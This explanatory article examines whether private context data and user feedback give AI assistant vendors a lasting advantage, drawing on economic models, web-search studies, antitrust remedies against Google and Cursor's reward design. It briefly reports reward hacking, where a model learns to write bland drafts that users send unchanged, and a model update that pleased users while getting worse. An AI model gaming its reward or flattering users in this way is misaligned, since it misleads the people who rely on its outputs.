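# Private Data and User Feedback as a Competitive Advantage for AI Assistants

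## What private context and user feedback are, and when they protect a firm

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and uses a general model to answer them. An agent is an assistant that also acts, for instance by sending a message or changing a record. Software companies now put both inside products that people already use for other work, such as code editors, office suites and customer-service desks. These companies can then see two kinds of data that their rivals may not. Context data is the customer's own material that the assistant reads while doing a task, including files, code, messages and records. The feedback signal is anything users do that shows whether an output was good.

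Many founders and investors think that private context and user feedback together make a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot cheaply copy or buy. In his letter *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Andrew Ng, who leads the venture studio AI Fund, says a data moat exists when rivals struggle to enter a market because one company has access to data that they cannot get. Economists and investors disagree about how often this happens. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing several kinds of data and several ways of using them, which are easiest to distinguish by following a single request.

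### One request through an assistant

Suppose an account manager at a firm that sells machine parts opens a complaint about a late delivery and clicks a button to draft a reply. The product first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive, starting with the complaint and the vendor's standing instructions. It then searches the records that this employee has permission to open and copies in the order, the delivery clause of the contract and two earlier emails, a step engineers call retrieval. If some of those records sit in another company's software, the product has to request them through an API, the interface through which one program reads from or acts in another, and that company can refuse. Finally, the product adds a few details from the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps from earlier sessions, for example that this employee signs with her first name and likes short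 replies.

The product sends the whole bundle to a base model, which is the general model, bought from a laboratory or downloaded, that the vendor built the product on. The model returns a draft. The employee cuts a sentence that offers a discount, rewrites the opening and sends the email. These actions are implicit signals about the draft. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which she ignores, would have been an explicit signal. In his lecture slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024), the economist Andrei Hagiu lists some of the features that chatbot makers have added to get more of both kinds, including a choice between several answers, responses that users can edit, and contests in which users vote.

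The vendor can now log the request, the documents retrieved, the model version, the draft, the sent email and the time between draft and sending. The difference between the draft and the sent email is the most informative, because it records a correction by someone who knows the job. The laboratory that supplied the base model processed the prompt and the draft, but does not see the sent email unless the vendor passes it back.

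The signal is noisy, though. The discount may have been against company policy, or this customer may have had too many already. And when someone in a hurry sends a poor draft unchanged, it is logged as a success.

Some data is created only when people use a product, and a large archive of older data is a poor substitute for it. *Is knowledge power?*, an article by Hagiu and Wright for a general audience, gives the example of x.ai, a start-up (unconnected with Elon Musk's xAI) whose software agent arranged meetings by email. In 2015 an interviewer asked its founder, Dennis Mortensen, whether Google's stock of calendars and messages was a threat. Mortensen replied that Google had no relevant data at all, because none of it recorded how people answer a scheduling agent. He had reason to play down the threat, but his point is sound.

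### Reading the data and training on it

A vendor can use this material in two ways. The first is to have the assistant read it during a task, as the product did with the contract and the notes. This doesn't change the model. It helps immediately, but it helps only the customer whose material it is, and only while the assistant has access. Rivals can easily match this benefit, because if the customer gives a rival's assistant access to the same records, it can read the same contract on its first day.

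The vendor can also train the model on this data, which changes the model's parameters. Product vendors seldom train a model from scratch. Instead, they do post-training, which is further training of a base model for a particular task or product. In fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, engineers give the model examples of good outputs to imitate, such as the email that the employee actually sent. In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. The reward might be 1 when a user keeps the draft and 0 when she discards it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure. For example, a model rewarded when people send its drafts unchanged may drift towards bland drafts that contain nothing to object to.

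For the economics, it matters more who gets the improvement. Within-user learning improves the product for one customer, based on that customer's past use. It can happen without training, as with memory, or with training, as when a model is fine-tuned for one company and closed to everyone else. Across-user learning improves the product for every customer, based on pooled data from many. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, repeat an example from Hagiu and Wright in which users of Grammarly, a writing assistant, correct its suggestions and the company uses the corrections to improve suggestions for everybody. A feedback loop is a cycle in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use.

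Pooling also worries customers. Frawley (2026), in *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, warns business readers that their data could soon improve their competitors' tools. Hagiu points out that, in response to such concerns, OpenAI and others already sell companies customised models whose learning is not shared with the general model. The vendor then gives up across-user learning from those customers, which is in theory the more profitable kind.

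### The Hagiu and Wright model

The theory comes from Hagiu and Wright (2023), *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, in the RAND Journal of Economics. Hagiu teaches at Boston University and Wright at the National University of Singapore. The details below come from the working paper of the same title, Hagiu and Wright (2020).

Two firms compete, an incumbent I and an entrant E, over an endless series of periods. A customer values the product of firm i at

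s_i + f_i(N_i).

The first term is the stand-alone value, which is what the product would be worth if the firm had learned from no one. The second is the learned value, which depends on N_i, the number of customers the firm has learned from so far. The learning function f_i never falls as N_i grows, but it may stop rising at some threshold. Both firms have the same costs. Each period, both set prices, and customers buy the product that gives them more value net of price. Because customers are identical, one firm wins the whole market each period.

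The interesting part is the pricing. Whoever wins a period learns from it, and the other firm does not, so both have a reason to sell below cost today in order to be better placed tomorrow. How deep a firm will go depends on how much future profit the win would bring, and that depends on how both firms will price later on. Hagiu and Wright solve this backwards, starting from the point at which neither firm has anything left to learn. The entrant wins now and in every later period if its stand-alone advantage, s_E − s_I, is at least

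Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summing over j = 0, 1, 2, …

and otherwise the incumbent wins for good. Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. Δ is a kind of average gap in learned value, with near periods weighing more than distant ones. It compares what the incumbent would have learned if it won every period from now on with what the entrant would have learned if *it* did. (The working paper writes out the thresholds separately; the formula above is the same thing in compact form.)

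So the outcome depends on more than how much data each firm has today. An entrant with less data can still win if its learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer, because it then has more to gain from each customer and will pay more to get them. Adding the same amount to both firms' value doesn't affect who wins. A better base model that every vendor can rent raises s_I and s_E equally, so it can change the outcome only if it also changes how much there is left to learn.

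The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that the firm that creates more total value over time wins. Customers may get little of that value, because what they receive depends on the best offer the losing firm would make, and that firm stops discounting to win them over as the winner's lead grows. In the model, the winner's learning can therefore leave customers worse off even as its product improves.

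### A worked example

This simplified example uses made-up numbers. The learned value is 10N/(N + 1), where N is the number of users in millions. It rises quickly at first, then slowly approaches a ceiling of 10. The last column of the table applies the formula for Δ, assuming that firms compete for a million customers in each period and that δ is 0.9.

| Situation | Incumbent's learned value | Entrant's learned value | Lead today | Stand-alone edge the entrant needs (Δ) |
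|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million users against 1 million | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 99 million against 9 million | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 million against 1 million, with a better base model that cuts the learnable part from 10 to 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the incumbent has eleven times as many users as its rival, a wider ratio than in the first row, but the lead has shrunk to less than a quarter of what it was there. If the curve were a straight line, the lead would have grown more than elevenfold. In the third row, neither firm's user count changes, but the lead drops from 4.0 to 1.6 because the base model now supplies most of what the incumbent used to learn from its customers.

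The last column is lower than the lead in every row because the entrant catches up quickly. After winning eight periods, it would have learned from 9 million users and stand at 9.0, while an incumbent that won the same eight periods would have risen only from 9.0 to 9.4. A farsighted entrant will sell at a loss to get there, provided it can raise the money and prices can change. Hagiu and Wright show that if both products are free and stay free, customers compare only what they see today. The entrant in the first row would then need the full 4.0.

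### What bends the learning curve

The result in the example depends on the shape of the learning curve, which varies widely between products. Hagiu and Wright give the smart thermostat as a case where learning soon runs out. The device picks up a household's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first of them, now has serious competitors. With driver-assistance systems, more data stays valuable for much longer. A modest amount of driving data may bring such a system to 90% accuracy, while reaching 99.99% takes vastly more. The accuracy curve therefore looks flat, but the last few points save lives. For the advantage to last, additional data must keep raising the product's value to the customer, and a technical score can be a bad guide to that value.

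A curve may also start flat, because the first few thousand examples do not improve the system. Hagiu and Wright study this S-shaped case and find that, contrary to the usual assumption, better algorithms do not always help the newcomer. If neither firm has reached the rising part of the curve, an advance that lets both learn from less data helps the firm closer to it. In their case that is the incumbent, because its lead arrives sooner. If both firms are already on the rising part, the same advance brings the ceiling nearer and helps the entrant.

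Buyers of dictation software such as Nuance's Dragon once had to train it to their own voices, and it improved the longer one person used it. Then researchers built systems that needed little or no such training because they had already learned from existing databases of speech, and many companies could offer the service. This is an example of the third row of the table, and the same change is the main threat to any assistant whose advantage lies in what its users have taught it. However, a stronger base model need not reduce what an assistant can learn from users. It may also make better use of a customer's files than a weak one could, which would make those files more valuable.

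Three other things can reduce a firm's lead, according to the same article. Data goes stale. Rivals copy improvements, though a visible one such as a redesigned menu is easier to copy than a better way of assigning calls to staff. Rivals can also find substitute data. The Tokyo start-up VAAK used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software to spot shoplifters, but other start-ups could obtain similar footage fairly easily.

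Hagiu considers naturally strong feedback loops rare, and gives Google search, Google Maps and Spotify as examples. In these products, ordinary use clearly reveals what people want, and the learning is fully automatic. Other firms have to clean and label data, ask users for their opinions or involve staff in the learning process. Firms choose how much of this work to do, and competition affects that choice. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models product companies that rent a base model and fine-tune it on their own data. In the model, stronger price competition leads these companies to use less data for fine-tuning.

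### Switching costs, network effects and expectations

So far the firms have learned across users. Suppose instead that they learn only within users, so that N counts how often one customer has used the product. Each use improves the product for her but does not improve the rival's. This slightly raises her switching cost, which is what she would lose or have to rebuild if she moved to a rival, without any contract or penalty. *The Memory Wars* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember, even compares leaving one to a "cognitive amputation".

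In Hagiu and Wright's model, within-user learning is less profitable for the firm than across-user learning. The condition for winning is the same, but farsighted customers see that each purchase weakens their alternative, so they demand a better price now. In a close contest where the loser is still discounting, the winner's total profit under across-user learning is 1/(1 − δ) times its profit under within-user learning, or ten times as much when δ is 0.9. This result depends heavily on customers being farsighted. If they consider only today's offer, they lose this bargaining power and the two kinds of learning yield the same profit. People who let a chatbot accumulate notes about them are probably not thinking about what it will charge in three years.

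Within-user learning has a plainer weakness too. It does nothing to attract a new customer, about whom both firms know nothing.

Across-user learning can protect a firm more, because it can create a network effect: a product becomes worth more to each user as others join. Hagiu and Wright count this as a network effect only when customers have to predict what others will do. If pooled data only improves the next version and customers can switch freely, they can choose the better product today and switch later, so they don't need to predict anything. They do need to when the product improves while they are using it, as cloud software does, when a purchase ties them to it for years, or when across-user and within-user learning occur together. In the last case, customers who know that leaving will be hard later want to start with the product that most others will use and improve. If everyone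 then expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent, they all stay, even where the entrant would serve them better.

In the simplest version of the model, both products are free and both firms start from nothing. If expectations favour the incumbent, the entrant needs a stand-alone advantage equal to δ times the smaller of two quantities: the value of pooled learning and the discounted average value of personal learning. If these are 4 points and 1 point, and δ is 0.9, the entrant needs an advantage of 0.9 points. If either kind of learning is absent, the required advantage falls to zero. A chatbot that both remembers each user and trains on everyone's conversations therefore has protection that neither feature would provide alone.

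Even then, Hagiu and Wright (2021) think policymakers should worry less about these data network effects than about the ordinary kind. In *Data-enabled learning*, they reason that people join a social network for the other people on it, whereas users of a product that learns care only about the quality that other users' data produces. A rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, and few customers think about how other users' data improves the product, because they cannot see it happen.

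The same article warns that a privacy rule that slows learning for every firm can entrench an incumbent that has already learned what it needs, because the rule most hurts firms that still have to learn. Forcing the incumbent to share its data may not help customers either. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now, and in some cases customers lose more from the higher prices than they gain once the data arrives.

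### Compounding, thin, or a matter of access

Proponents of the loop think it compounds. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) argues that companies run largely by AI agents gain "compounding intelligence" and that a rival would need equivalent data flows to copy them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the same cycle as a substantial barrier to entry. Both papers describe the mechanism but don't measure it, and as the worked example shows, a loop can continue indefinitely while the lead it produces shrinks.

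Courtney Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly. In *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), she argues that the large technology companies draw on several layers of data at once, so a study of any single market will miss the advantage. Google, for example, has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products and can use what it learns on one to improve another. Radsch also thinks dominance is more likely where across-user and within-user learning combine, which agrees with the theory. Hagiu and Wright's model has only one market, so it leaves out the reuse of data between products. Radsch documents that this reuse happens but does not measure how much it improves the receiving product.

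The opposite view, that data advantages are usually thin, is best known from *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* by Casado and Lauten (2019), two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that most so-called data network effects are only effects of scale, and unusual ones, because each new piece of useful data costs more to find than the last and adds less. Their evidence is a study by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs on a customer-support chatbot. The first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of the questions, and coverage then levelled off near 40%, because customers phrase most questions in ways that nobody repeats. The study covers only one chatbot and predates the language models that now handle unfamiliar wording. If anything, those models strengthen the investors' argument, because a vendor no longer needs old transcripts to understand a new sentence. Casado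 and Lauten do expect data to protect a firm if its sources are few or will deal with only one vendor, or if customers trust it with material they would show to nobody else.

In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for executives, Hagiu and Wright write that people mostly "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". Manne and Auer, who doubt the case for tougher antitrust enforcement, point out that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT took the lead. This is good evidence against the idea that a large archive of data is enough to decide which firm leads. It provides little evidence about feedback, because before 2022 hardly anyone had records of people using such an assistant.

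Abbott (2026) updates the sceptical case in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*. Rivals of a data-rich firm can now retrieve a customer's documents at the moment of use, fine-tune a model, generate synthetic examples, start from a publicly downloadable model, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Abbott cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones narrowed on some benchmarks from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, also reports rapid change. Quality-adjusted model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and a developer that reaches the best combination of quality and price keeps that position for only a few months.

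These figures concern base models, however, and suppliers of base models can compete hard while the owner of a product built on them faces little competition. The OECD lists switching costs and user lock-in as risks among applications. Abbott's examples support the same point. He writes that the key inputs for an assistant in a factory may be the customer's own sensors, machines, manuals and maintenance records. The customer owns this data and can in principle open it to any vendor, but it often sits inside someone else's software.

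On another view, the advantage lies in access control, which means deciding who may reach the data, whether or not anyone learns from it. Radsch treats this control as a source of power separate from a firm's data and its feedback loops, and says it is exercised through terms of service, licences, exclusive deals and APIs. Google trains its models on YouTube videos and has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. Reddit restricted access to its users' posts and then sold it to Google and OpenAI in $60 million deals. In Hagiu and Wright's notation, closing an API to a rival assistant lowers s_E, the entrant's stand-alone value, because an assistant that cannot open the contract writes a worse email. This advantage does not depend on a learning curve, so it does not flatten out with scale, and a better base model does not remove it. It lasts as long as customers,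 courts and regulators tolerate the restriction.

Some investors are already betting on this. The title of Messer (2026) gives his advice: *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it data and lets it act. In December 2025, the venture firm Foundation Capital argued that the next trillion-dollar platforms will be "systems of record for decisions". The research company Forrester reports this argument in *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, but doubts that the opportunity is as open as it sounds, because many disciplines have been building parts of such systems for years.

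### What the cases test

The three views lead to different predictions, and a single company can provide evidence for more than one of them. Web search has the longest record for measuring how fast extra user data loses its value. For Cursor, a coding assistant, the question is whether a vendor can use acceptances and rejections to improve its model quickly enough to stay ahead. For Fin, a customer-service agent, it is whether training on conversations from one trade is still worthwhile once general models have improved. Slack and SAP limit what outside agents may do with the data in their software, which raises the question of whether such limits protect an owner whose own assistant has learned nothing special. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the question is how much people lose by leaving if they can take their saved memories with them.

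The remaining questions are whether the data is good and whether the vendor may have it. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o cast doubt on the value of user feedback, since a model can please its users while getting worse. GitHub Copilot raises the questions of whose interactions a vendor may train on and what happens to the feedback loop when the most valuable customers refuse. Google's phone keyboard suggests that a firm might avoid the consent problem by learning from what people type without collecting it.

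## Web search: the longest record of what user data is worth

Search engines have logged what people type and click for about three decades. Economists can therefore measure how much a search engine improves as people use it more, which they can only guess at for AI assistants. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Antitrust authorities have argued that its store of past searches helps keep rivals out, and Google has replied that extra data soon adds little. A US court and the European Commission have since ordered Google to share some of that data.

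### How clicks improve results

When someone searches, the engine logs the query, the links it showed, their order and what the person clicked. If most people who type a certain query skip the top link and settle on the fourth, the engine can move the fourth link up for the next person. When two differently worded queries lead people to the same pages, the engine can also use clicks from one to help rank results for the other.

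This works quickly for common queries. For a rare one, the engine has few clicks or none and must rely on the text of the pages and any other information it has about them. Rare queries make up much of the traffic. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that 38.7% of searches in a year of logs from Microsoft's engine Bing were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, put rare queries at 74% of traffic in data from Cliqz, a small engine in Munich.

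The two figures are hard to compare because whether a query is rare depends on the size of the log. The queries that Klein and colleagues call rare came up about once a week among the people whose searches Cliqz could see. Many of the same queries may come up on Google every hour. Part of a large engine's advantage is that fewer of the queries it receives are rare in its log.

### More data on the same query

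Popular queries come with more data than rare ones, but they can also be easier to answer, as "facebook.com" is, so simply comparing the two exaggerates the effect of data. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries from German users at twelve levels of data, from everything it had down to 0.1%, while keeping its algorithm and web index fixed. For 493 of these queries, two research assistants and more than 500 paid online workers rated the top five results on a seven-point scale. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced which list.

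For popular queries, Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best quality, and the raters liked its results about as much as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's ratings were much lower than for popular ones, while Google's were only slightly lower. Cliqz's ratings for rare queries were still rising when it used all of its data. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

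The study's design probably exaggerates how much losing data hurts results for the rarest queries. To imitate a smaller log, the researchers multiplied every click count by a fraction and rounded down. A link with a single click vanished as soon as the data fell to 90%, whereas an engine that lost a random tenth of its log would keep most such links. But the algorithm also kept the settings it had learned from the full data, which makes the results with little data look better than they should. I don't expect either problem to reverse the contrast between popular and rare queries.

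Allcott and colleagues studied the same relationship at Bing, a much larger search engine. They took 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year and tracked each for the next twelve months. They measured the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks the top result. People who search for a news event on the first day may click differently from those who search later, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing replacing the top link.

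The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so each doubling adds about the same amount, an estimated half a percentage point or so, whether a query goes from 10 searches to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The curve never goes flat, as believers in data moats maintain, but sceptics point out that each gain of this size takes twice as much new data as the one before.

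The earlier *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) also followed new queries, on two large engines. It found that going from 300 searches to 1,900 raised the click-through rate by about 2 points. The Bing estimates imply a rise of 1.5 points, so the studies mostly agree on the value of more searches for the same query.

### More data on the same person

An engine can also learn from what it knows about the person who clicks. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) concluded from Yahoo logs that this within-user data speeds up across-user learning. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a zoo's website. The click is more useful if the engine knows whether this person usually reads about animals or about cars, because it can then show the zoo to similar people and a car dealer to the rest.

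A 2019 draft of the article, *Data Network Effects*, describes the study's design in detail, though the published figures may differ. The logs cover about 80 million searches by 29 million users in July 2010. People tend to try the top link first whatever it is, so Schäfer and Sapi counted a search as a success if the last click landed on that link. They then compared the first 100 searches for each query with the last 100. Among queries that started with a 25% success rate and drew 10,000 searches in the month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where users had long histories and by about 4.8 points where they had short ones.

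Even the long histories averaged nearly five logged searches per user, compared with just under three for the short ones. The histories were not assigned at random, and queries that attract heavy users may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the theory that a firm gains most when it learns both within and across users.

*Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) seems to contradict the idea that keeping user data for longer improves search results. Under pressure from European data protection officials, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker compared British web traffic before and after each change, using the engines that had not changed their policy as a control. If results had got worse, more people should have left for another search page to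 try again, but they found no significant difference in how often this happened. They also found none when Yahoo increased the period to 18 months in 2011.

However, these policies mainly removed identifying details such as internet addresses. The engines could probably still count which links people clicked for each query, so the study is better evidence about old personal histories than about click data in general. The measure is also imprecise. The average search site in the data received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine, and the margin of error on the estimated effect of Yahoo's cut is too wide to rule out a rise of about a quarter in that figure. The two studies could both be right if searches from the past week help much more than searches from a year ago, which may hardly help at all.

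### Whether users respond to better results

Better results protect a firm only if they win or keep customers. Allcott and colleagues tested this link with 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers, 96% of whom used Google for most searches. A browser extension recorded what they did. When the researchers made Google users choose an engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. When they offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to keep using it without further payment. Two-thirds of those who kept using it said Bing was better than they had expected.

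The researchers also deliberately made Bing worse for some of the people who had switched, by having the extension reverse the order of the ordinary results on every page. These participants noticed and rated Bing lower. But Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two halves of their study to estimate what would happen if Google had to give Bing its click and query data. Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, but Google's share of US desktop search would stay at 88.9%, and the average user would be better off by one cent a year. Correcting people's beliefs about Bing and removing inattention and switching costs would have a much larger effect, raising Bing's share from 11% to 24%. The researchers call the data-sharing estimate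 speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to all others, but the finding still held when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allows.

Klein and colleagues, by contrast, consider mandatory sharing necessary for more competition in search, though probably not sufficient. Much of the disagreement comes from how much data the recipient starts with. On a logarithmic curve, an engine with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind, while one with an eighth is only three behind. Cliqz was much closer to the first position, and Bing is close to the second. This fits the human ratings, in which Bing's results for rare queries were already well ahead of Cliqz's.

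The choice of quality measure explains less of the difference between the two papers. Clicks and human judgement had a correlation of only about 0.5 in the Yahoo data, but by either measure, quality improves with more data and the gains shrink as data accumulates. The papers differ more because Klein and colleagues measured only the quality of search results, while Allcott and colleagues also asked whether better results would lead anyone to switch search engines.

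*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, reports an experiment with a small Chinese search company that used the market leader's data for the suggestions it shows as people type. Removing that data for a random group of users reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6%. The loss is noticeable but hardly large enough to decide who leads the market.

### The American remedy

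In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, chiefly through contracts that made it the default engine on phones and browsers. He based the ruling partly on data, because the defaults brought Google queries that its rivals then lacked. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google collects in 13 months. In one comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The comparison counted each query once, however often people typed it, so it describes rare queries much better than typical searches.

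In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors", but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. Competitors get a snapshot of part of Google's index, which lists web pages with their addresses, the dates when Google first saw and last visited them, and a spam score for each. They also get the user data behind two ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue is a vast log of queries, the results Google showed and how people interacted with them, including where they hovered. RankEmbed is a model that Google trained on search logs and human raters' scores. Google does not have to share its algorithms or advertising data, and it must apply privacy safeguards before it releases any user data.

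To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search. Makers of AI chatbots can apply. Mehta saw them as a serious threat to Google's position, which is partly why he chose milder remedies than the government wanted.

His ruling also includes a fact that supports Google's side of the economic argument. Google trained RankEmbed on about a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models, yet the new model produced better results because a better algorithm had replaced a great deal of user data. The improvement was greatest for rare queries, where Cliqz had been weakest.

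Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. They care more about these payments than about data, probably because the default determines which engine people ever try, as the experiment with Bing suggests. *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, which would also remove the basis for the data-sharing order. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

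Meanwhile, the parties are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies. Google has complained there that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### The European duty to share

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, gives rival search engines a right to data about what people search for and click on Google. The EU did not have to win a monopoly case first. The obligation has applied since March 2024, but the law did not define what counts as adequate data. The European Commission did so in a binding decision on 16 July 2026. Google must start sharing under the new terms by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies* (2026).

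AI assistants that search the web are eligible to receive the data. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that recipients can include "search-enabled AI chatbots" as well as ordinary search engines. Recipients will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). The records give the searcher's location only by statistical region, which in the EU usually has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants.

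The hardest dispute was over privacy, because the most valuable queries also reveal the most about users. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 658,000 users with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A search engine can prevent that by not linking one person's searches together, but a single query may still contain a name, an address or an illness. It can protect people better by withholding every query that only a few people have typed, but this also removes most of the data a small rival needs.

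Google proposed a filter that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries, and the Commission rejected it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told AP that Europeans' searches would reach unfamiliar companies "without adequate anonymization of the data and without user knowledge or consent". Google benefits commercially from a strict filter, but the AOL case shows that the privacy risk is real. The Commission requires Google to anonymise the data before handing it over. It won't be clear whether Google can do this without also removing the rare queries until the actual records can be examined.

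If recipients of even a generous dataset can't tell which searches came from the same person, they can't build the user histories that made learning faster at Yahoo. They will get the part of Google's advantage that comes from having many users, but not the part that comes from having many searches by each user.

### From clicks to finished tasks

The learning curve probably has the same shape for AI assistants. Every vendor will soon handle common requests well, so any advantage from user data will lie in the unusual ones. RankEmbed suggests that better models will shrink that advantage too, because they can handle new requests by drawing on what they learned elsewhere. Users also responded only weakly to worse results on Bing, so a slightly better assistant may not win the market. An assistant preinstalled in an office suite may keep its users because, like Google's users, they never try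 another.

Search engines get feedback much more easily than agents do, though. A click takes the user a second and refers to one link out of about ten. An agent may work for an hour, open forty files and send three messages before anybody looks at the outcome, and often nobody records an opinion of it. If the customer rejects the work, the vendor still has to find out which steps went wrong.

A hypothetical search engine with ten million searches a day would collect millions of clicks daily. If a vendor had 10,000 customers who each gave its agent five tasks a day and judged one task in ten, it would collect 5,000 judgments. Each judgment can contain more information than a click, especially if the customer corrects the work instead of just rejecting it. But thousands of people type the same search query, while hardly any two customers ask for the same change to the same files, so almost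 every agent task poses the same problem as the rare queries that hurt Cliqz. Counting earlier users' choices is therefore of little use, and the vendor has to train a model that can apply a correction from one customer's task to another's.

A legal requirement to share data would also be much harder to apply to an agent's records than to search queries. Queries are only a few words long, yet regulators and Google have disagreed for years about how to anonymise them. An agent's log can contain a customer's contracts, source code and private messages, and if these were removed, a rival could not tell why the outcome was good or bad.

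## Cursor: a coding assistant trained on what its users accept and reject

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, made by Anysphere, a San Francisco company that does business as Cursor. The editor started by completing a programmer's next few lines and now also runs agents that carry out whole tasks. Users can choose among models from several laboratories, and Cursor trains some of its own. In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares, partly to get Cursor's records of how developers work.

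Cursor uses people's reactions to train its models because it can't simply count what earlier users chose, as a search engine does. Its engineers have described how they do this for Tab, the autocomplete model, and for Composer, the agent.

### When Tab should make a suggestion

Each time a programmer types a character or moves her cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts what she will do next. If it shows the prediction, she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Sometimes no model, however good, could tell from the code so far what she wants. Tab should then show nothing, because a wrong suggestion would distract her.

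One solution is to filter suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, ran a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, because its large model already represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can.

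They did this through the reward. Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The engineers can then give a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

With p = 0.4, showing the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing. With p = 0.2, the average is −0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. The same method works for any threshold t. If the reward is 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is p − t. The model only has to learn which choice earns more reward in each situation, so it doesn't need to be given p.

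Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

### How rewards change the model

Tab learns from these rewards by a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model seen as a set of probabilities: in a given situation it shows one suggestion with some probability, another with some other probability, and otherwise nothing. Because it chooses partly at random, it tries different things in similar situations, and training shifts the probabilities towards whatever earned more. In symbols, the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ is

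∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ].

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the action the model took, and R is the reward that followed. The term π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in state s, and its gradient gives the change in each parameter that would make action a more likely. E is an average over many requests. Cursor can compute everything on the right-hand side because it has the model's probabilities and can see whether the user pressed Tab.

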